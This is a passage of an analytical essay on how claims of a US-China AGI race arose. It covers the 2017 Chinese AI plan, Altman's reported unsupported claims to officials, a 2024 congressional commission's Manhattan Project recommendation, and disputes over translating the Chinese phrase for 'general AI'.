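CSET also became a route into government. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces much of the work behind America's October 2022 chip export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. The controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI, so they seem at odds with a grant that came with a warning against chasing superiority. Dafoe's agenda suggests a reason to support them on safety grounds, which is that a larger lead might leave more time for caution. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving,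 is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

### How much did the plan cause?

American fears of losing an AI race to China predate the plan, though Transformer dates them to 2017 and introduces the plan as their starting point. Kania asked whether AI would be the next US-China arms race in March 2017, four months before the plan came out. The plan gave people with such fears an official text to quote and a date to worry about.

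The plan also came too late to start the field of AI strategy. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the field grew for the same reasons as AI safety research, but about two years later. He gave most credit to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and to AlphaGo. At the Asilomar conference in January 2017, several people had already remarked that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years before. This is one person's account, but Dafoe was at the center of the field and had no obvious reason to play down the plan.

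Dafoe named Putin's remark as the most prominent stimulus for the arms-race idea. The remark explains the sudden interest in a race between states better than it explains the interest in China. Zwetsloot's reading list has several works on China but only two pages of a congressional report on Russia, whose investments he judged to be much smaller. If a quotation had been enough to direct the strategists' attention, they would have studied Russia more.

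Chinese research would have attracted attention without the plan. By Ding's figures, China accounted for about a fifth of presentations at a leading AI conference in 2015. Matheny had co-chaired the task force that wrote the Obama administration's 2016 AI research strategy. The strategy reported that China had passed the United States in journal articles on deep learning, so he knew about China's progress at least nine months before the State Council released its plan.

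The strongest evidence that the plan itself had an effect comes from people who used it directly. Ding wrote a report about it, Zwetsloot assigned it, and 80,000 Hours opened its case for China specialists with it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh probably had it in mind. These cases suggest that the plan led strategists to study China sooner and gave them a specific document to study. The published record shows only that Dafoe's agenda and the founding of CSET came after the plan. Grant memos or private correspondence from 2017 and 2018 might show more, particularly about CSET, whose founders hired China experts but did not give China as a reason for creating the center.

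## Claims of a Chinese AGI program: OpenAI in 2017 and a congressional commission in 2024

In 2017 and 2018, security analysts and AI risk strategists mostly wrote about a Chinese government that wanted to lead the world in AI. A few influential Americans went further and said that China was already trying to build AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials this in 2017, and a member of a congressional commission told Reuters something similar in 2024. Both claims came with a proposal for large amounts of public money.

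### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes its reporting on China. According to that summary, Altman told U.S. officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state program on the scale of America's effort to build the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars from the U.S. government to keep pace. This was a huge sum for OpenAI at the time; Open Philanthropy, an early supporter, had granted it $30 million.

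When the officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never supplied it. Intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One of them concluded that Altman was using it as a "sales pitch".

Neither Kanchwala nor Transformer, which also describes the episode, gives a month, so Altman may have spoken to the officials before or after the State Council released its plan that July. His reported answer suggests that the plan did not prompt his claim, since he could have given the officials a copy if he had been relying on a public document. The plan also contains no project resembling the one he described.

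The story calls for some caution. Farrow and Marantz were investigating whether people close to Altman trusted him, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). An episode in which he appears to mislead the government fits that theme. The official who called the claim a sales pitch was inferring a motive. Kanchwala writes that Altman reportedly tried to "deceive" the government, but Altman may have believed a rumor, and Kanchwala's account includes no response from him or OpenAI. Even so, Altman had several chances to provide evidence. A project of that size would also have needed laboratories, researchers and computers, which intelligence agencies know how to look for. Their failure to find any is fairly good evidence against the claim, though not proof.

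Altman often compared AGI to the Manhattan Project. When he made the comparison to government officials, he emphasized urgency and national competition, but with people worried about safety he talked about the dangers of AGI and the need for countries to coordinate. Many AI risk strategists were in the second group, so they may have heard little of what he told officials.

OpenAI's staff also disagreed about competition between countries. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, reportedly proposed partnerships among AI laboratories around the world to prevent an arms race, and the company's leaders resisted. According to Kanchwala, another proposal would have had countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for access to OpenAI's technology. That idea is hard to reconcile with a warning that America had to stay ahead of China.

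### How the race became a race to AGI

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) dates the claim of a US-China AGI race to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Altman's meetings took place five years earlier, but most prominent Americans who warned about China in between were concerned with something other than an AGI race.

Transformer traces these warnings through the companies that made them. After the 2017 plan came out, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the technological contest to the space race. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the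 United States and that the country that best integrated new technology into warfare would win. The Pentagon raised its request for AI funding from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These arguments were about products, weapons and budgets, and did not depend on AGI.

According to Transformer, three ideas spread among Biden administration officials after ChatGPT made AGI seem closer: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead that no rival could reverse. All three had circulated among AI risk strategists for years.

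If the first country to build AGI can dominate the others permanently, even a small chance that China is trying seems to justify a large American effort. This argument depends more on assumptions about the technology than on anything a Chinese official has written. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. The allies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a military strengthened by AI.

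### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He described AI as a decisive strategic technology and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. To stay ahead of China, he wanted the United States to spend about a trillion dollars on computing and electricity. People in Silicon Valley had discussed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for years. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could run one, credits Aschenbrenner's essay with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

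Altman had reportedly described a Chinese AGI project that already existed. Aschenbrenner instead warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that China's leaders had not yet understood its importance in mid-2024. That is hard to reconcile with the State Council having started an AGI program seven years earlier. His warning therefore fits the industrial-policy reading of the 2017 plan better than the AGI reading, even though he was arguing for a race.

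A forecast like this is harder to check than Altman's claim because it concerns a decision that nobody has made, rather than a laboratory that intelligence officials could search for. It also doesn't specify what would change Chinese leaders' minds. A trillion-dollar American program openly aimed at AGI would be one of the most likely causes.

### The commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard testimony from Ding in 2019, formally recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and the defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating,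 which moves an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue.

On the day the report came out, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. The story left out the middle of his quote, which may have included his reasons. But he had helped lead the commission's work on the subject, and the chapter should contain whatever evidence the commission had.

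The chapter contains no evidence of a Chinese AGI program. It covers the 2017 plan in one sentence, as a call for more funding and support to make China "a leader" in AI by 2030. This is milder than the translators' word "primary" and much milder than Schmidt's summary. The sentence cites the Chinese text and a 2019 piece by Kai-Fu Lee. The commission also followed Chinese commentators in treating AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie in May 2017 as the "Sputnik moment" that started the national effort, but work on a national program had begun in 2016.

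Most of the section on AI compares what the two countries could do.

| Part of AI development | What the commission reported |
|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese companies about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Three American companies with 67 percent of the world market, three Chinese companies with about 8 percent |
| Language models | Estimates from early 2024 that China trailed by one or two years, though by June some analysts thought two Chinese models had reached GPT-4's level on some measures |
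| Data | Chinese advantages in surveillance and consumer data, American advantages in quality and diversity |
| Top 2 percent of researchers (2022) | 57 percent working in the United States, 12 percent in China |

The researcher figures are the most worrying for the United States, because China's share had been under 3 percent in 2019. They show that China was getting better at AI, but they don't show that it had made AGI a national goal. The commission concluded that the United States led in most of the technologies behind AI. It also cited a study of China's "diffusion deficit", the weakness that Ding had described.

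Some of the commission's evidence counts against a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained that so many models wasted computing power. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably concentrate its scarce chips in a few places. China was also building a national network to pool its data centers' computing power. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in the wider project, and other sources had invested more than $28.4 billion. Planners wanted the network to make computing available across the country for many uses, so it is at best weak evidence of an AGI effort.

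Chinese regulators were also slowing the country's own companies down. They required each company to test a model with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to list 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them political. The commission thought this could hold back China's AI ambitions.

The military evidence concerns AI for particular tasks. The commission cited a CSET study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020. Of the 119 that appeared to involve AI directly, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent for intelligence and surveillance, and only 4 percent for command and control. The commission warned that this was a small, unclassified sample from before ChatGPT. The study gives good reason to expect the Chinese military to use more AI, but it provides little evidence about AGI.

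Witnesses at the commission's February 2024 hearing, which Helberg co-chaired, supplied some of the chapter's material. CSET's testimony reviewed investment trends and the main institutions behind China's commercial development of AI. The chapter supports the commission's recommendation that Congress consider restricting Chinese batteries in important infrastructure by showing that Chinese producers had 77 percent of the world's battery-making capacity in 2022. It gives no comparable evidence for the AGI recommendation.

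### Lovely's critique

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that America build it. He asked why the report didn't include solid evidence for Helberg's claim if such evidence existed. Lovely wrote that the report had 344 endnotes, but the technology chapter alone has more than 600. The correction helps his case, since the commission had plainly looked at many sources.

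Lovely then quoted the 2017 plan's 2030 goal in full, from New America's translation, and argued that its target of 1 trillion RMB for the AI industry suggested ordinary industrial growth. He converted the target to about $190 billion in current dollars and compared it with a forecast that the AI market in 2030 would be worth $155 billion in China, $224 billion in the United States and $827 billion worldwide. On these figures, China could meet its target without dominating the industry. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person every year, and nobody who expected that would set such a modest goal.

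Lovely's comparison leaves out the plan's other target for 2030, 10 trillion RMB for "related industries". By his conversion, that would be about $1.9 trillion, more than twice the forecast for the world's AI market. The two figures aren't comparable, because related industries presumably include many products that merely use AI, but the plan looks more ambitious with both targets than with one. Even so, he is right on the more important point that sales targets of any size are an odd way to describe a project to build AGI.

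A better objection is that a public document from 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT. Lovely later accepted that the plan was not the best guide to China's current intentions. He had also cited newer evidence, including a July 2024 Party document that Matt Sheehan considered the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached China's top leaders. Lovely did not claim that China wasn't trying to build AGI, but said the burden of proof lay with people who claimed it was.

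Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the chapter, but they are not evidence about what China was doing. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only matched people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, so Congress could not tell from it what it would be paying for.

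He compared the episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped justify a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. The comparison is fair as a warning about acting on unsupported claims, but an AGI program would be harder to detect than missiles, which satellites could photograph, because some of the work could take place inside ordinary companies and data centers.

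In November 2024, Transformer cited the policy analyst Dean Ball's observation that the Manhattan Project idea looked more like a throwaway line than a serious proposal. The missing research supports his view. But others soon took the recommendation seriously. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, lists it among the growing calls for the government to help secure advanced AI research.

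### The commissioners' defense

Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. In February 2025, two other commissioners defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025), though they weren't answering Lovely directly. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model whose quality surprised many Americans.

Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the commission, said Americans "should assume" China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency than weak regulation. He called the timing of DeepSeek's release "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls.

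Kuiken's argument is reasonable as a precaution. Governments often prepare for threats they can't confirm, and DeepSeek had shown that outsiders could underestimate Chinese laboratories. But his argument doesn't support Helberg's statement that China was racing to AGI, because it would apply equally well if China were not. DeepSeek's success is also better evidence of a company's ability than of a government's plans. If policymakers should assume the worst whatever the intelligence agencies find, it is hard to see what evidence could persuade them that there was no race. In 2017, an investigation by intelligence officials had exposed the weakness of Altman's claim.

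Precautions also carry risks, since Dafoe had warned that fear of a race can start one. An American program with "racing" in its description would give Chinese leaders a good reason to begin the effort that Kuiken feared. Kuiken did not discuss this possibility in the interview. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer did not address whether any owner could control it.

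Kuiken also told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". This was a fair description of the leading American companies, but using it as evidence about the Chinese government is an example of the mirror-imaging that Ding warned against in 2018. The Wire China makes the same criticism in its headline, which says that American companies are the ones racing to AGI.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

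In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The company argued that the right policies could ensure that democratic American AI "continues to prevail over [Chinese Communist Party]-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". OpenAI was now describing an American lead that the government had to protect, whereas in 2017 Altman had reportedly asked for money so that the company could keep pace with a secret Chinese project.

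Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that OpenAI had used competition with China to support every policy it proposed. The company wanted faster data center construction, more use of AI in government, and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. All three would help OpenAI whether or not China was trying to build AGI.

The proposals could still be right. If Chinese companies could train on books and articles that American companies had to pay for, copyright law would affect the competition between them. Data centers matter to almost any kind of AI race. But these arguments concern commercial and technological rivalry, and there was plenty of evidence of that, including in the commission's own chapter. OpenAI could have made them without invoking a contest between political systems.

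### Sincerity and self-interest

The Transformer article acknowledges that some people who talk about the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. The article argues that the race narrative is misleading, based on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, but its examples are useful for judging both explanations.

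The main evidence for self-interest is that people have used the same threat to argue for many different policies. Anthropic cited competition with China to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Each company's conclusion about China matched its commercial interests. Samm Sacks of New America said of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

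The supposed goal of the race has also changed. Biden officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first. The Trump administration still spoke of a race, but several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

There is also good evidence that the concern about China is sincere. When two Axios reporters interviewed Biden's senior officials on background, every conversation came back to China. Those officials had no chips or AI models to sell, and they imposed export controls that cost American chip companies business. Anthropic's support for the controls is harder to judge, because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. But Amodei's other beliefs about how much AI will change are consistent with his fear that China could overtake America economically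 and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

Aschenbrenner shows why the two motives are hard to separate. Soon after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and it reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion. He has profited from the kind of spending he called for, which is a reason to read the essay skeptically. But someone who expected AGI to transform the world would probably make the same investments, so the fund is also evidence that he meant what he wrote.

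The claim about China would be no more accurate if the Americans making it sincerely believed it, and its effects in China don't depend on their motives. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is one person's remark, but it suggests that American talk of a race can weaken the position of people in China who want more caution.

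## One phrase in the plan: "AGI" or "general-purpose AI"

Lovely relied on New America's translation when he argued that the 2017 plan looked like ordinary industrial policy. Readers can't tell from that translation that the Chinese text uses the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which many people now translate as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Some readers take the phrase as proof that the State Council set out in 2017 to build AGI. Others think it means "general-purpose AI", which could describe any system with many uses, including one far less capable than a person.

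The phrase occurs once in the State Council's Chinese text, in a box that lists eight areas of basic theory. The first area, "big data intelligence", has five topics, and the last is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The other four are methods that combine data with existing knowledge, computing based on language and images, deep reasoning and creative AI, and decision-making with incomplete information. The plan does not define the phrase or include it in the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

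### Three translations

DigiChina and FLIA each translated the whole plan, including this phrase. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a third version of the phrase in its article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), which argues for the AGI reading.

| Version | English wording |
|---|---|
| DigiChina | "data-driven common AI data models and theories" |
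| FLIA | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory" |
| Jamestown Foundation | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |

Most of the Chinese words are easy to translate. *Shuju qudong de* means "data-driven", *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *shuxue moxing yu lilun* means "mathematical models and theories". Chinese nouns usually have the same form in the singular and plural, so "model" and "models" are both correct.

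The difficult word is *tongyong*, which describes something that people can use widely or interchangeably. Depending on context, "general", "general-purpose", "universal" and "common" are all reasonable translations.

It is also unclear which words *tongyong* modifies. If it modifies "artificial intelligence", the topic is mathematical models of general AI. If it modifies the whole expression that follows, the topic is general mathematical models that apply to many kinds of AI system. DigiChina's "common AI data models" fits the second interpretation. So does another item in the same box, on swarm intelligence (the study of how groups solve problems together), where *tongyong* clearly describes "computing paradigms and models".

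DigiChina's "data models" is a mistranslation, however. The Chinese word is *shuxue* ("mathematics"), which the translators may have confused with *shuju* ("data"), since both words begin with the same character. "Common AI data models" sounds like a shared format for databases, and few English readers in 2017 would have connected it with machines as capable as people.

DigiChina's version does use "general" prominently elsewhere, but to translate a different Chinese word. A list that includes chips and language processing is headed "Key General Technologies". The Chinese word there is *gongxing*, which refers to features that several things share, so "common" would have been a better choice. The FLIA translation of the State Council document instead used "Key Common Technology" for the list and "general artificial intelligence" for the disputed phrase. Its readers had a better chance of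 noticing the phrase, although the word order is unusual in English.

The FLIA and Jamestown versions differ by only one letter, so the AGI reading depends on more than the translation. The Jamestown article states that the plan "defines" new-generation AI to include this research topic and AI with strong generalization. One passage is an item in a list of topics and the other describes a goal of machine-learning research, so neither is a definition. The article later states that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the phrase by name, but its own quotation from the plan contains the phrase.

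### What researchers mean by the phrase

In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, Kuo interviewed William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET analysts who reject the "general-purpose" translation. They trace the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to the AI researcher Pei Wang. Wang proposed it for the same idea as "AGI", a term his colleague Ben Goertzel popularized in English in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, which is literally "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI".

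Hannas and Chang's team studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that authors used the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. This is good evidence that the phrase can mean AGI and that Chinese researchers often use it that way. It is weaker evidence of what officials meant in 2017, because government documents can use a term more loosely than specialists do.

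In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people write about AI risk, a commenter recommended an article that takes the opposite view. Its title denies that the 2017 plan included "a goal of building AGI". According to the commenter, the article argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation.

The plan's vocabulary gives this argument some support. *Tongyong* appears five more times in the Chinese text, describing chips, software, technical standards, a computing architecture, and swarm-intelligence paradigms. Each time it refers to wide or shared use, not human-level ability. But a word can have a special meaning inside a fixed term, as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence."

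The phrase's position in the plan also supports the modest reading. The drafters put it under big data, while Li Meng, the vice-minister who presented the plan, said that "strong AI" would need breakthroughs in brain science. If they had meant that kind of AI, they could more naturally have put the phrase under the box's separate item on brain-inspired computing. This argument is now less useful for judging what the research might lead to, because large language models have shown how general a system trained on data can become.

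The disagreement is partly about the English term. The LessWrong commenter pointed out that "artificial general intelligence" need not mean AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, since the words imply only ability in several domains. A CSET study of Chinese research also uses "AGI" as another name for "broadly capable" AI. On that definition, the plan's drafters may well have wanted research on AGI. The people who feared a race usually had in mind a system that could match or replace people in most intellectual work, and the plan's phrase alone doesn't show that its drafters did too.

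The CSET study also states that China "announced" its intent to create AGI in the 2017 plan. That claim is too strong on any translation. Even if the phrase means AGI, the drafters were asking researchers to study its mathematics and theory, which a government can support without having decided to build AGI.

### Other passages that sound like AGI

Several other passages in the plan could suggest AGI, especially in English. The most striking is the hope for hybrid intelligence that would "approach or exceed" human levels, but the drafters meant people and machines working together. A doctor using a good diagnostic system, for example, could outperform other doctors even if the system couldn't do most of a doctor's work. The research topics for hybrid intelligence include keeping a "human in the loop" and linking brains with computers, and the proposed platforms include online education, driving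 systems and support for running nuclear power plants safely. Some of the topics, such as causal models and intuitive reasoning, would also be useful for building AGI, but the stated goal is a system that combines people and machines.

The plan's goal of "superhuman" perception is narrower and involves sensors and software that detect things people can't see. Its reference to "large-scale super intelligent computing" is easier to misread, because the Chinese words for "super intelligent" can also mean "superintelligence". The drafters listed the phrase beside an AI supercomputing center, so they almost certainly meant computing facilities.

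The drafters also wanted AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, a system generalizes when it works well on examples outside its training data. An X-ray program generalizes well if it can read images from a new hospital, even if it can do nothing else. The Chinese word, *fanhua*, is unrelated to *tongyong*. The FLIA translation leaves the word out, so its readers could not have taken this passage as evidence that the plan meant AGI.

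The work on brain-inspired intelligence more plausibly counts as AGI research. The drafters wanted theories of how brains encode information, remember, learn and reason, as well as computer systems capable of common-sense reasoning and "intelligence growth". They listed brain-inspired intelligence among the fields in which China should make major breakthroughs by 2030, and grouped it with research that might cause a "paradigmatic change" in AI. If strong AI depends on brain science, as Li Meng thought, this research could have been an early step toward it. But he gave a date of around 2050 for strong AI, so officials had little reason to treat it as a target for 2030.

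Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, tried to explain the plan's worry about "robot alienation" in an August 2017 LessWrong discussion of the commentaries by Creemers and colleagues. He could read the Chinese, and said that *yihua* (异化) combines characters for "different" or "abnormal" and "transform". Chinese writers usually use it for Marx's theory of alienation. He found few other examples of the word next to "robot", and guessed that the drafters meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values". Another participant passed on a friend's suggestion that it referred to people losing their jobs to robots.

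Wei Dai's guess fits the passage better. The drafters mentioned robot alienation together with safety supervision, as a problem for international study, and dealt with job losses separately, in passages on retraining. They could still have meant something less specific, such as robots that behave abnormally. Either way, wanting to study the danger doesn't show that they planned to build machines that could cause it.

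Wei Dai also retranslated the plan's section on supervising AI, because he thought the English version obscured its relevance to safety. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security", and the translators had chosen "security" throughout that section. In his version, the government would monitor AI safety, give early warnings, and oversee algorithms from design to use. An AI risk strategist who read only the DigiChina translation could therefore have underestimated the plan's emphasis on both general AI and safety.

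### The phrase in later documents

The phrase became much more prominent in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, a group of 24 senior Chinese leaders, said that officials should "attach importance" to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that no official summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted the technology before, and treats this as a change of policy because the 2017 plan and its successors had rarely mentioned general systems.

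Heide used "general artificial intelligence" and noted that translators also choose "AGI" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* uses only "AGI" in its headline, so readers may not realize that the term can be translated in other ways. The state-run Economic Daily, explaining the Politburo's statement, defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition is more ambitious than software for a single task, but it does not require the system to match human abilities.

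Local governments have used the phrase in both senses. In May 2023, the city of Beijing adopted measures on *tongyong rengong zhineng* that dealt largely with computing power and data for large models. The measures also called for "exploring new paths" toward it through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot. That December, Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of *tongyong rengong zhineng* that attracted more than 120 companies. The organizers must have meant existing general-purpose systems, because there was no human-level AI to apply in 2023. By contrast, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with government support, has the same phrase in its Chinese name and aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.

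National leaders have not used the phrase consistently either. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, Helen Toner pointed out that the official summary mentioned neither general-purpose AI nor AGI. She was struck by how closely it resembled the Party's earlier statements, despite the changes in the technology. This makes it hard to trace a steady rise in official interest from the phrase alone.

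### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, China's government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy through 2030. It encourages innovation in several technologies, including AI agents and embodied intelligence, and calls on the country to "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能发展路径).

Specialists again disagreed about the translation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new plan, Paul Triolo wrote "artificial general intelligence", although the 2017 translation he had worked on used "common AI" for the same Chinese words. Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, preferred "general-purpose AI" because she thought the phrase described how people could use the system, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasize human-like intelligence. She thought "pathways" implied a longer-term goal, and noted that the government's 2026 work report did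 not mention AGI.

The AGI translation is more plausible here than in the 2017 plan. Companies were already selling general-purpose models in 2026, so an instruction to explore paths toward them would have been oddly late. But the Chinese phrase could also mean exploring how to develop an existing technology further, so Costigan's translation is still possible. Either way, "explore" is a cautious verb, and the phrase takes up half a sentence in a document that mentions AI 52 times.

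The LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* began with that half-sentence. The poster found the wording concerning, but inferred from its brevity that the drafters probably didn't understand AGI's importance. When the commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and might mean "general-purpose AI", the poster agreed that this changed things.

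The poster later made a different argument, that the 2026 wording would commit state resources in a way the 2017 wording had not. The poster reasoned that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that the government usually ties the promotion of provincial leaders to the priorities in five-year plans. The commenter still considered the phrase ambiguous and warned against drawing conclusions from a machine translation.

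The poster was right that a five-year plan carries more authority than a plan for one technology. But Sheehan had found that the 2017 plan also influenced local officials who wanted promotion. Its drafters also assigned big data intelligence, the research area containing the phrase, to a national megaproject. That assignment tied the 2017 wording more closely to research funding than the half-sentence from 2026 was.

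The new plan supports AI with substantial resources, including computing clusters and government purchases of computing services. Triolo also saw banks increasing their lending to technology companies. But those resources are for AI in general, and the half-sentence gives no target or budget for AGI. Triolo thought that five-year plans had become "high-level guidance". The poster expected more concrete policy documents in the following months. A budget or deadline in one of them would be much better evidence of a commitment to AGI.

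## The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

Some analysts have looked for a Chinese AGI effort in laboratories, research papers and company plans, where the translation of one phrase matters less. Most of this work comes from CSET, where William Hannas, a former CIA analyst, and Huey-Meei Chang have led a series of studies using Chinese sources. These studies offer far more evidence than the congressional commission did in 2024. Hannas and Chang believe China is trying to build AGI with state support, and that people who follow only large language models will miss much of the effort.

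### Thirty institutions

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, tried to find out which Chinese organizations were working toward "general AI". They listed ten organizations in each of three areas: ordinary machine learning; "brain-inspired" AI, which borrows from the structure or workings of the brain; and direct links between brains and computers, along with chips modeled on neurons. They chose the organizations for their standing, their published research and their declarations of intent in Chinese online sources.

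Some Chinese AI plans are hard to explain as industrial policy. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) planned to employ a thousand researchers and sought a "grand unified theory" of intelligence. Its leaders expected AGI to be the focus of international competition in AI over the coming decade. A national laboratory led by Baidu announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI. A five-year Huawei investment plan assumed general AI by 2030 and self-improving superintelligence after that.

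Other entries are much weaker. A hospital center in Shanghai uses brain implants to treat depression. Hannas and his co-authors included places like this because AGI might come from understanding the brain or connecting it to computers, but the hospital has good reasons to treat depression whether or not Beijing cares about AGI. Bohai University is on the list mainly because an AGI enthusiast in its education college runs conferences with Pei Wang.

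The paper also defines "general AI" broadly, as software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, even if it is less capable than a person. It lists the AI safety advocate Zeng Yi as a supporter, though the remark it quotes says only that "a certain general ability" might make a system more robust. The paper answers this kind of objection by calling it "irrelevant" whether the research reaches human level, because broadly capable AI would bring an authoritarian state comparable power. That may be right about the consequences, but it leaves open whether China is trying to build the human-level system that AI risk strategists have in mind.

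The 2022 study puts a lot of weight on another phrase in the 2017 plan, "first-mover advantage", which was already central to Hannas and Chang's 2021 paper, *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*. The study takes the phrase to imply an ever-widening lead, since AI might design better versions of itself. This is an inference, because "first-mover advantage" is a common business term that fits chips or technical standards just as well.

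Hannas and his colleagues were willing to infer a lot in their study of Xiamen University. An American researcher had dropped the university's AGI program from his worldwide inventory in 2017, and they looked for signs that the program had come back. They found a new AI institute, some papers on AGI, and 93 papers written with Tencent, which had declared AGI a goal. They admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI program, then called this "likely a distinction without a difference". But a university can work with a company that wants AGI without trying to build AGI itself.

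Hannas and colleagues recommended a permanent unit of about a dozen linguists, analysts and engineers to monitor Chinese AI. They wanted it to warn of breakthroughs and prevent overreaction, since they feared that misinformed pundits could push America into a "dangerous and unnecessary" arms race. They stood to benefit from the proposal, which would expand their own project, and they said openly that China topics were the most likely to get funding. Their first list of search terms also had errors. It translates "architecture search", a method for designing neural networks, with the Chinese word for buildings, and it gives "RSI" as a stock-market indicator even though it also lists "recursive self-improvement".

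### What Chinese scientists published

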